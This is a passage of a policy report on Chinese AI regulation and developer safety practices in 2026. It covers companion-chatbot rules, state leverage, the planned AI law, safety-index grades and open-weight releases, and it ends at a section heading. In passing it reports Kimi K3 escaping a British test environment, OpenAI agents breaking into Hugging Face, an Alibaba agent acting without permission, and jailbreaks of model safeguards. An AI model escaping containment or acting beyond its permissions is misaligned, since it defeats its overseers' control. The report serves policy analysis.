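On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued rules on AI services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. The rules, which took effect on July 15, exempt customer service, work assistants and research tools that involve no such relationship.

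Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes rules that bar providers from designing services to make users emotionally dependent and from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Providers must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours, and step in if a user seems suicidal.

A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a service, adds features or makes a major technical change, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It files a report of the assessment with provincial regulators, who review it every year. App stores must verify the filing before they list the app. After a serious incident, officials can summon the company's legal representative. Penalties rise from warnings to fines and suspension.

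ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the two largest consumer AI apps in China, had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. In early July both announced that they would shut down user-created companions. Tencent's Yuanbao had already dropped a similar feature on June 30. Qwen closed its humanlike companions on July 10 and its other custom agents on July 15, the day Doubao closed its own, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026) reports that users protested at losing their chat histories. Some had modeled their companions on dead relatives.

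All three companies acted within 14 weeks of the rules' publication, before the authorities had issued detailed standards, and there is no sign that regulators fined any of them first. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba cited the resulting uncertainty when they closed the features. When a rule is vague and the penalties are real, a large company may find it safer to remove a feature than to work out how to make it comply.

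Compliance was uneven. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Catbox, one of the apps the CAC had penalized in April. Catbox's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, still described age checks as something the platform "may" require. Just Security found that smaller companion apps kept running and that minors could get around age checks by registering with an adult's identity number. It also noted that emotional dependence, the rules' main target, is not a separate category in the safety assessment.

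The episode is good evidence that Beijing can change the largest companies' products quickly, but weaker evidence that it could get companies to test frontier models well. A company loses little by closing a feature when its general chatbot stays online, whereas a serious test of a model's biological skills takes specialists and time. A company also cannot withdraw model weights it has already published the way ByteDance withdrew its companions.

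### State money and computing power

An investor can make demands before it provides money, or afterwards through a board seat. In May 2026 China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a financing round at DeepSeek, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news. It would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese developer of large language models. ETO's figure of $45 billion for the round is probably DeepSeek's valuation, since the company raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) the following month.

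The June investors included the Chinese government, but ETO's entry does not name the chip fund. Founder Liang Wenfeng kept full voting control, so the shares gave the state little power to order safety tests. The state can still influence him because he has many other reasons to stay on good terms with it. There is no public evidence that any investor asked for safety tests.

Officials can also block deals. In April China stopped Meta from buying Manus, a developer of AI agents, and ordered the companies to undo the transaction. The state could in principle refuse an investment or a merger until a developer had tested its models.

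Beijing could also influence developers through computing power, which they need in large amounts. The government reportedly plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in national AI computing infrastructure and to require 80 percent domestic sourcing. It could add a safety condition, such as reserving some computing time for dangerous-capability tests. That would also address the complaint Graylin heard in Shanghai that chip shortages leave laboratories with too little capacity for safety work.

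Local governments are less likely to impose such conditions. After 2017 they competed to attract AI companies with generous subsidies, according to Singer and Sheehan, and a city that demanded expensive tests could lose companies to its neighbors. Governments also buy AI, and Beijing has encouraged local officials to deploy it quickly in critical infrastructure. Officials running a power grid would have good reason to ask whether an agent obeys a stop command, but no known purchasing rule requires frontier-risk tests.

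### Party committees, guidance and limits on staff

Chinese companies must allow Party members to set up a Party organization in the workplace, through which the Party can monitor managers and tell them what it wants. During the crackdown, state entities also took board seats in some technology companies. There is no public account of a Party committee at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot taking a position on a model's safety. Such discussions would normally be private, so the lack of public accounts is weak evidence that they never happen.

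Officials also give informal guidance and consult companies before they write rules. In July 2026 regulators led by the commerce ministry were consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls on advanced technology, Trivium China reported in a summary published by Sinica Podcast. These talks were mainly about keeping technology in China, but officials could raise cyberattacks or biological risks in the same kind of meeting. There is no evidence that officials privately asked Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba to limit their models' hacking skills, though such a request would fit the fact that the three companies did so at nearly the same time.

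The state can also restrict developers' staff. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. Such limits are more likely to hurt frontier safety than to help it, because engineers who cannot meet foreign evaluators have fewer chances to learn their methods or to explain why a model escaped from a test environment.

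### Ethics and reporting in place of regular tests

Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who helped draft the filing standard, said in an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, that China's rules do not require regular red-teaming of the most capable models. According to ChinAI, oversight of these models depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Zhang would very probably know of a formal testing duty if one existed, but she might not know, or be free to discuss, what officials ask of companies in private.

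The developer of a companion chatbot must reassess it after a major technical change and submit to a yearly review. By contrast, a company whose new model has become much better at designing pathogens must go through the usual filing if it offers the model to the Chinese public, but that process is mostly about content. Otherwise the government depends on someone at the company to recognize the danger and report it. That person may have a financial stake in the launch, and may miss the danger if nobody has tested for it.

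ETO lists a draft Chinese regulation that would require ethics reviews for AI that could endanger people or sway public opinion. According to Zhao's *China's new AI rules*, China introduced more detailed, operational rules on AI ethics, agents and humanlike AI in July 2026. An ethics review would at least leave a record of whether a company had considered a danger, but it would improve frontier safety only if the reviewers could examine test results and delay a release.

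### Why strong powers stay unused

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control over technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. The 2020 crackdown came when Chinese companies led in facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent the following year. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leadership faced an American lead in AI, growth of about 3 percent, and youth unemployment that reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. When the CAC proposed strict rules on generative AI in April 2023, scholars objected publicly, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The CAC adopted many of the scholars' suggestions in the final version.

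Beijing's confidence in its AI and the strength of the economy used to rise and fall together, but since DeepSeek's R1, Beijing has been more confident while the economy has remained weak. A frontier-testing rule would apply to a handful of companies that the leadership counts on for growth and prestige. Those companies could lobby to soften it, as Baidu and others did with the 2023 draft.

Concern for growth is only part of the explanation. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reads Xi's July speech as putting stability ahead of near-term gains, and points to Beijing's willingness to slow model releases and restrict Nvidia chip imports as evidence. If she is right, officials would accept somewhat slower progress for the sake of safety. They may not consider the danger close enough yet, as CAICT's ranking of loss of control suggested in 2025.

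Responsibility is also divided among agencies. The science ministry led AI policy until 2020, the CAC dominated during the crackdown, and the leadership later gave the NDRC, the economic planning agency, a larger role in innovation policy. Each has a different idea of what AI policy is for. The CAC can block a chatbot, but its experience is in controlling information, and none of the three is the obvious agency to decide how capable a model may become in biology. Even the rules on humanlike chatbots, which the CAC already supervised, required five departments to agree.

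The evidence that regulators lack technical staff is indirect and comes mainly from the lawyers' reports of outsourced chatbot tests and the CAC official's admission about missing guardrail tests. Regulators could ask the Shanghai AI Laboratory to do the difficult tests, so a lack of staff explains delay better than inaction. A shortage would matter more once a rule existed, because regulators who cannot judge a company's results may accept whatever it submits.

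### The national AI law

A national law could make one agency responsible for frontier risk and create a duty to test, which China lacks. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it would work toward such a law, as DigiChina recorded. Its plans for 2023 and 2024 mentioned a draft "AI Law" for the legislature. The 2025 plan referred only to legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI, which looked like a retreat.

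Zhang disagreed that the project had stalled. In two essays that AI Safety in China summarized, she argued that Beijing would first add AI provisions to existing laws and pass small, targeted rules, then build toward a comprehensive law. Her example was the Road Traffic Safety Law. In August 2026, lawmakers reviewed a draft revision of that law that included a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The humanlike-chatbot rules also fit her account.

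Officials began to speak of the law with more urgency in 2026. Justice Minister He Rong said in March that the government would speed up research into AI legislation. On July 31, about two weeks after Xi's speech, the NDRC promised to speed up the AI Law itself, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the commission's innovation department, spoke of accelerating "basic, comprehensive" legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. None of the three is reported to have given a date for a draft.

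Several groups of scholars, including those led by Zhou Hui and Zhang, have written drafts of their own, which have no legal force. Caixin reported that a Zhejiang University version came out in October 2026. In 2025 Zhang and a colleague, He Jiaxin, proposed exempting open-source developers from some obligations, such as algorithm registration, if they published model cards and risk assessments, took precautions against misuse, and fixed flaws that users reported. Such a rule would reward developers for publishing safety information, which few Chinese developers do. But the proposal limits the exemption to non-profit use, so it might not apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba, which sell access to their models.

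Two other scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University, want lawmakers to begin by removing barriers to AI development, according to China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Over three to five years, they would also move the rules on registration, transparency and security assessments into higher-level legislation, which would make the rules easier to enforce. Unless lawmakers also changed what the assessments cover, the stronger rules would still mostly concern content.

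The NDRC's November plan combines both aims. Wang promised regulatory sandboxes, which would let companies experiment under looser rules. The commission also plans transition periods and guidance to make compliance easier, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. Báo Mới presents the plan as an effort to prevent loss of control. Caixin's short account of the same briefing mentions safety standards for AI's whole life cycle but not loss of control, so that emphasis may come from the foreign press.

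Wang's most useful demand was that developers and operators disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, as the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* (2026). It is not yet clear whether companies would have to inform the public or only the government, or what would happen if they refused. If the law required public disclosure and set penalties, Moonshot would have to explain how Kimi K3 got out of the British sandbox.

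## What the developers publish about safety

Chinese developers can decide for themselves what to tell the public about their models' dangers until a disclosure duty like the one Wang proposed becomes law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, found that none of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had published a safety framework by June 2026. Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance are not in the index, and none of them is known to have published a framework either. Most of what the companies publish concerns content safety, although Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba began to address hacking or biology in autumn 2026.

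### DeepSeek's reports on R1 and V4

DeepSeek's fullest safety document covers an old model, R1. It is a 12-page section that accompanied the peer-reviewed R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek tested R1 with harmful requests from public and in-house collections, in many languages and with jailbreaks. It rated the model itself as moderately safe, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it higher with the company's own filters switched on. The filters are not part of the downloadable weights, so they protect only people who use R1 through a service that runs them.

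The technical report on the much stronger V4 models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has no safety section in its table of contents. Its evaluation chapters cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents and work as an agent. DeepSeek also built its own tests of everyday usefulness. It collected about 200 programming tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept the best 30. It wrote 30 office tasks, such as a joint marketing proposal for a bubble tea brand and the Beijing subway, and had people score the answers without knowing which model had produced them. In a survey of 85 of its developers and researchers, 52 percent said V4-Pro could be their main coding model.

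DeepSeek therefore knows how to run careful evaluations with expert tasks and human graders. Testing whether V4 helps users create a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack would need the same methods, with biologists or security specialists writing the tasks. V4 is also strong enough for the results to matter. DeepSeek estimates that V4's reasoning trails the best closed models by three to six months. On a standard test of repairing real software, a skill that partly overlaps with attacking it, V4-Pro scored 80.6 percent, against 80.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

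The lack of a safety section for V4 is weak evidence about what DeepSeek did in private. The company trained more than ten expert models and merged them into V4. It gives mathematics, coding, agents and instruction following as examples of the subjects they covered, so another expert could have covered safety. DeepSeek also had to meet the CAC's content standard to offer V4 to the Chinese public. The unnamed source who spoke of frontier-risk tests in 2025 may have been right, and the company described its work against reward hacking in October 2026. But the public record counts against Beijing's claim that safeguards keep pace with capability, since DeepSeek published 12 pages on safety for the weaker model and no safety section for the stronger one.

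### Alibaba's account of its methods

Alibaba has described its safety work in more detail than DeepSeek, mainly in the chapter it published in April 2025 with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a body under the industry ministry. According to the summary in AI Safety in China, Alibaba first adjusts a model using examples of good answers and pairs of better and worse answers, chosen to fit Chinese regulations and culture. Before release, its staff attack the model with two in-house tools. Moyu simulates the conditions in which customers will use the model, and RedChain automatically generates attacks that can combine text with images, switch languages or extend over several messages.

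Once the model is running, Alibaba can answer common questions from a library of approved replies. If the library has no reply, filters screen both the user's question and the model's answer. To screen questions, Alibaba adapted Prompt Guard, an open tool from Meta that detects attempts to manipulate a model, and says its version blocks fewer harmless messages. It has also released its own guard models, the Qwen3Guard series, which label a prompt or an answer as safe, controversial or unsafe. A business that runs Qwen on its own servers can use them to replace some of the filtering that Alibaba does in its app, though nothing forces it to.

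Some of Alibaba's red-teaming goes further than the filing standard, which does not require jailbreak tests. This is evidence that a Chinese company will do safety work beyond the written rules. The aim is still mostly compliance, and the chapter leaves out catastrophic risks.

The chapter also contains a risk matrix that grades applications by industry, ethical sensitivity, technical features and audience. Systems that could seriously affect public safety, privacy, social order or the economy count as high-risk. TC260 recommended a similar grading 17 months later, in version 3.0 of its Governance Framework. Version 2.0 names Alibaba in its acknowledgements, so the regulator may have taken the idea from the company. Both could equally have taken it from abroad, since the European Union's AI law also grades systems by their use.

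By 2026 Alibaba was saying somewhat more about how its models behave. The Future of Life Institute credited it with being more open than its peers about its models' "misalignment propensity", meaning their tendency to act against their developers' or users' intentions. The institute also recorded an incident in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission, and its reviewers thought the company had handled it properly. The November statements about Qwen4-Max directly address attack skills and dangerous tasks. In 19 months, Alibaba had moved from a long description of content controls to a short claim about frontier risk. The claim would be more useful if Alibaba published the tests behind it, including how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers.

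Tencent published a score for Hy4 on designing biological experiments, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how experts and novices do on the same test and whether the testers used a version of the model that does not refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test such "helpful-only" versions. These tests are especially relevant for open-weight models, since users can retrain such models not to refuse.

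### Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax

Zhipu has the clearest obligation to publish a framework because it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. It also talks to foreign assessors more than the other Chinese companies do. In each of the last two rounds of the Future of Life Institute's survey, it was the only Chinese company to respond. In 2025 it let outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship and said it would defer to external authorities in an emergency, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It also said it was developing a plan for existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end humanity's control over its future.

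Seven months after that report, the institute gave Zhipu some credit for its arrangements for handling incidents and limiting threats from models used inside the company. By June 2026, 16 months after the Paris deadline, Zhipu still had not published a framework, and the institute reported no existential-risk plan.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected to relying on the state, and one called deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The objection is stronger because the guidance in TC260's framework describes deception and loss of control but sets no threshold at which a developer must stop. A company that waits for the government to set a threshold has none in the meantime, and the Seoul text called for companies to set their own.

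Moonshot's documents, like DeepSeek's, are detailed about engineering. The abstract of its July technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how the company trained a model with a trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, without a sudden jump in the error rate. A year later, the company promised in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that a technical report would give more details on training and evaluation, so customers could use K3 before they could read the full evaluations. The model card, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), explains which software each rival model used in the coding comparisons. This kind of detail lets readers judge whether a test was fair, and a good report on dangerous capabilities would need it too.

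Moonshot also had unusually prominent outside testers. Britain and the United States published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) after K3's launch on July 16 but before the planned release of its weights by July 27. The assessment does not show that Moonshot invited them, because anyone could reach K3 through its public service. If it did not, the testing is more informative about the two governments than about the company. Testing between the two dates could still, in principle, have led Moonshot to delay the weights.

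MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025 and has since released several generations of models, up to the M4, announced in December 2026. Like Zhipu, it has committed to publishing a safety framework, but it gets less attention from foreign assessors. The institute chooses companies for its index partly by their rank on a public model leaderboard, and MiniMax was not among the nine it selected in April 2026. It therefore misses one of the few regular checks on whether signatories have kept their commitments.

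### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance created a department in 2026 whose name suggests a safety team. Cheng, in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, calls it "AI data and security", while TechNode calls it "AI data and safety", presumably because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. The department reports at the same level as Seed, which builds ByteDance's models, and Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. Its head, Adam Wang (Wang Yinglei), used to run live streaming and platform responsibility at TikTok.

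Unnamed sources told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that the department works almost entirely on training data. It sets data standards, buys and synthesizes data, cleans it and judges its quality for all of ByteDance's models. It has around 1,000 people and combines several older teams, one of which included security and compliance staff. None of the sources mentioned testing models for biological, cyber or autonomous dangers, so the department's creation is not evidence that ByteDance has begun frontier-risk work. ByteDance had not commented.

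ByteDance now has a large department that could remove attack skills from the training data of all the company's models, as Alibaba says it did for Qwen4-Max. But ByteDance requires a return-on-investment calculation for each data project, which would hinder this work because the benefits of making a model less useful to attackers are harder to count than the costs.

### The six companies compared

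In this table, "unclear" means that public evidence does not settle the question, so it should not count against a company. A company without a published framework has no published thresholds either.

| Developer | Framework and thresholds | Biological, cyber or autonomy tests | Outside testers | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | No section in the V4 report; methods against reward hacking; an unnamed source reports internal tests | Unclear | Unclear |
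| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | Says Qwen4-Max does not make dangerous tasks substantially easier; some disclosure of misaligned behavior | Unclear | A safety team for Qwen and a company-wide security team |
| Zhipu | None by June 2026, though due in February 2025 | Shared some of its process in 2025; little for assessors to judge in 2026 | Yes, with freedom to publish | A dedicated safety team |
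| Moonshot | None known | Says it limited the upgraded Kimi's cyberattack ability | UK AISI and CAISI tested K3; unclear whether by invitation | Unclear |
| MiniMax | None known, though due in February 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| ByteDance | None known | Unclear | Unclear | A data and security department, with no known frontier-risk role |

Alibaba and Zhipu have safety teams but no safety frameworks. Neither company has publicly said which test result would make it delay a release. Committing to such a threshold is harder than paying for a safety team because it could one day keep the company from releasing a product.

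### A Chinese framework with yellow and red lines

A developer that wanted to make such a promise could start from a Chinese framework instead of a foreign one. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the only full Chinese one known so far. It covers everything from identifying a danger to deciding who in the organization is responsible for it.

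The paper sets red lines, which mark risks that nobody should accept, and lower yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. A model that has crossed neither kind of line is in the green zone, where the developer may release it in the usual way and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen the safeguards and control who gets access. In the red zone, it must suspend deployment, development or both. For example, a developer might draw a yellow line at a model that reliably helps with steps in making a pathogen that novices usually get wrong, and a red line at one that could guide a novice through the whole process.

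Unlike the AIIA commitments, these rules set a consequence for a bad test result. They also come close to what the Seoul commitments require. AI Frontiers called the framework and its accompanying tests a significant step forward, because Chinese institutions had previously done little on strategic deception or weapons proliferation. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from UK AISI, which makes it easier for foreign researchers to check the methods.

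No commercial developer is known to have adopted the framework, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had not publicly adopted any such framework by June 2026. The companies have several reasons to hold back. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains models that compete with theirs, and no regulator requires the framework. It would also be awkward for companies that publish weights, because they give up control over access. A developer that took the yellow zone seriously would have to keep models in that zone closed, at least at first, and the laboratory's own tests placed some existing models there. An adopter would therefore face a decision about its current business, even if the red line seemed far away.

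The framework makes it harder for companies to use the excuse that frontier-risk thresholds are a Western idea unsuited to China, because it contains thresholds written by a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is the only organization known to have graded several Chinese developers repeatedly on their safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

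One of the seven is CnAISDA's Zeng Yi. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how he graded the Chinese companies.

The table shows each company's grades in December 2025 and then in summer 2026. Mistral, a French developer, joined the index only in 2026.

| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+, F | D, F | D, F | D, D- | F |
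| Current harms | D, C- | D+, C- | D+, D- | F, F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D-, D- | F, D- | F, F | D+, D | F |
| Existential safety | F, F | F, F | F, F | F, F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D, F | D+, D- | D, F | D, F | F |
| Information sharing | C-, D | D+, D | C-, D- | C, D | D- |
| Overall score | 1.12, 0.88 | 0.98, 0.87 | 1.02, 0.47 | 1.17, 0.65 | 0.33 |

The Chinese companies score close to the weakest Western ones and far below the best. In December the lowest Western score was Meta's 1.10, slightly below Zhipu's and no more than 0.12 above Alibaba's and DeepSeek's. Meta then improved to 1.32, while Elon Musk's xAI fell behind Zhipu and Alibaba. By summer all three Chinese companies were ahead of Mistral, although DeepSeek's lead was small. Anthropic came first with 2.66, and Google DeepMind, in third place, scored more than twice as high as Zhipu.

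Small differences in the table mean little. The panel changed between the two editions, and the institute added two indicators on current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. With so few graders, one harsh grader can move a company from a D to an F. DeepSeek's fall is harder to dismiss because its grades dropped in four of the six domains and its overall score more than halved.

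All three Chinese companies fell to an F in risk assessment, which covers a company's tests of its current flagship model. Zhipu's grade fell most sharply, although the institute had praised it in December for sharing more about its process. One likely explanation is that disclosures about an older model do not count for a newer one. If so, a developer has to publish with every major release to keep its grade, and the Chinese companies release new models often.

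The panel had little to work with when it graded safety frameworks. Neither Zhipu nor Alibaba had a framework, but each got a D- because the reviewers gave some credit for signed commitments and safety teams. The institute also recommended, in the same words, that all three companies publish a framework, do safety research beyond what regulators require, and set up a whistleblower policy.

The grades do not fully reflect the Western companies' problems. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases making the promise depend on what competitors do. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm. A Chinese company that published a framework now would be doing so while the leading Western companies loosen theirs.

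### Does the index favor disclosure in English?

A Chinese company could object that the index mainly measures how well a company documents its practices for foreign readers. Zhipu and Alibaba write their most detailed accounts of testing in Chinese for the CAC and do not publish them. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect something different.

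The choice of indicators lends the objection some support. Of the ten indicators on information sharing, five concern voluntary cooperation:

- reporting under a process created by the G7 countries, which do not include China
- signing the European Union's code of practice
- keeping the Seoul commitments
- answering the institute's own survey
- endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists agree that it is safe

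The AIIA commitments are not on the list. A company that cooperated fully with the authorities at home could miss all five.

The grades for current harms also support the objection. They depend more on how models behave in tests, and less on company documents, than the other grades do. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C-, ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral. But the tests mainly cover everyday safety, and the institute itself regards benchmark results as a minimum. DeepSeek got only a D-.

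To try to correct for the problem, the institute's staff give the graders a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain, including the draft rules and recommended standards that companies follow in practice. In December the reviewers praised China's requirements on content labeling and incident reporting, which they said gave Chinese companies better basic accountability than Western companies on some indicators.

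Language is a poor explanation for the failing grades in risk assessment. Mistral and xAI, which face no language barrier, also got some of the lowest scores. The graders' survey asks about external testing before release, models used internally, and safety practices, so companies can use it to report tests they haven't published. Zhipu answered the survey and still got an F. Readers of Chinese have not found the missing material either. Concordia AI saw none of it in Alibaba's 2025 chapter, and CAICT used OpenAI as its example of limits on frontier risk.

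The objection therefore probably explains some of the low grades in information sharing and governance, but little of the low grades in risk assessment and safety frameworks. The companies could test the objection by publishing in Chinese. If Zhipu published its overdue framework in Chinese, at least one member of the panel could read it.

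## Open weights, staged release and export controls on models

Unlike a safety framework, model weights cannot be withdrawn once a company has published them. Several times in 2026, Chinese developers had to decide whether and when to publish the weights of models with strong hacking skills, while officials worked out how much control they wanted over such releases. The officials' clearest effect so far is a registration step that delayed two companies by a few days at most. Officials may also have influenced the limits that developers put on cyberattack skills, because rules Beijing proposed in October would ban the export of AI with strong skills of this kind.

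### What a developer gives up with the weights

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China points out that a company can withdraw a dangerous hosted model the same day. Once the company publishes the weights, however, an attacker can keep the old version even if the company fixes the problem. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 which found that people could remove safeguards from open models quickly and easily. TC260 conceded both points in version 3.0 of its Governance Framework. Whether an open-weight model is "safe and controllable" therefore depends mostly on what it can do at release.

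*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a future rule under which developers would open a model in tiers, and must first give credible evidence that they can reduce the risks enough. At present, Chinese companies can publish weights without showing anyone test results for frontier risk.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a senior Zhipu engineer's argument for worrying less about open-weight models. The engineer said that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, which does, already has stronger models. This is a fair point about rival states, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who can rent computing power for a small attack on a poorly defended target.

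Open weights can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then ran Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, according to Uren. A model that processes live attack code would also be useful to an intruder.

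Beijing has reasons to tolerate the risk. Chinese ministries, banks and the military can run an open-weight model offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut off their access. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to published models. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only five percent of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that open release partly makes up for this by letting developers around the world improve Chinese models. Zhipu's Li Zixuan gave a commercial reason for open release, saying that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service.

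Beijing would also have much to lose from an accident. Schaefer describes two bad outcomes: an attack on China's own infrastructure using a Chinese model, and an attack elsewhere that other countries blame on China.

### Five releases between June and November

| Model | Launch | Weights | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | June 13 | Published under the permissive MIT license | No known delay |
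| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 | None known for the gap |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | August | Staged release | Unclear, but Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control modified copies |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 | None known for the gap; Moonshot limited the model's cyberattack ability |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | November | Closed | Unclear |

On June 12 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a report that researchers had bypassed Mythos 5's safeguards. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software vulnerabilities, according to RANE, a risk intelligence firm.

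Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, which gave outsiders, including the British and American governments, time to test it before anyone could download it. The delay may have been a safety measure, but a commercial motive explains it at least as well. Moonshot was the only company selling access to the model during those eleven days. It had more customers than it could serve and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch, Scientific American reported. Moonshot had also announced the date for the weights in advance, and it is not known to have named any finding that would have changed it. Cheung and Wang say the upload came a day early, while other reports give July 27 as the promised date, so the weights came out either on schedule or a day early.

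Zhipu's change of approach is more suggestive of caution. In June it published the weights of a model with strong hacking skills. By September 10, AI Safety in China was describing the release of the model's successor, announced in August, as staged. Zhipu admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights, which is a reason a cautious company would give for going slowly. It is unclear how long the stages lasted, or whether a bad test result at one stage would have stopped the next.

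Alibaba moved from open to closed weights within three months. Chinese media had reported an internal dispute in January, in which the technical team wanted to publish weights in full and managers cared more about income from paid access. Whatever the motive, keeping Qwen4-Max closed lets Alibaba control access to the model, which makes its safety promises easier to keep.

Moonshot kept almost the same gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, twelve days instead of eleven. It also limited the model's cyberattack skills, a new measure that stays useful after the model is downloaded. Moonshot had several possible reasons for the limit. K3 had escaped from a British test environment, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot in July of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. A less threatening model might have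 helped Moonshot in both Washington and Beijing.

### From closed meetings to a draft rule

Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the strongest models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The commerce ministry led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Reuters reported on July 7 that officials were considering export restrictions or licenses for both open and closed models. They had also discussed restricting funding for AI start-ups and treating leaks or theft of Chinese AI technology as an offense under the National Security Law. Moonshot and DeepSeek were not among the companies named.

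Legal scholars were debating how to divide models into tiers. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three:

- For basic and general-purpose technology, developers would only file with a regulator.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within a strictly controlled circle.

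Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone learn how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose weights could help people find system vulnerabilities. This comes close to setting a red line with a consequence, which the AIIA commitments do not do. Neither proposal is law, but by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience.

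In his July 17 speech, Xi first urged countries to "encourage open source development and cooperative sharing", then turned to safety and human control. Schaefer takes this order as a sign that openness has priority. She guessed that Beijing would reconcile the two aims by letting companies offer a new model online immediately but requiring approval before they published the weights. Moonshot had already chosen to delay publishing K3's weights until after its online launch, but that delay did not involve an approval step.

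Ten days after the speech, Moonshot published K3's weights. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a former White House adviser, had written that he was surprised Beijing still allowed this for such a capable model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, such releases may benefit Beijing by improving foreign developers' opinion of China and, when the models are cheap, by challenging the business of high-priced American companies.

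### What the October draft covers

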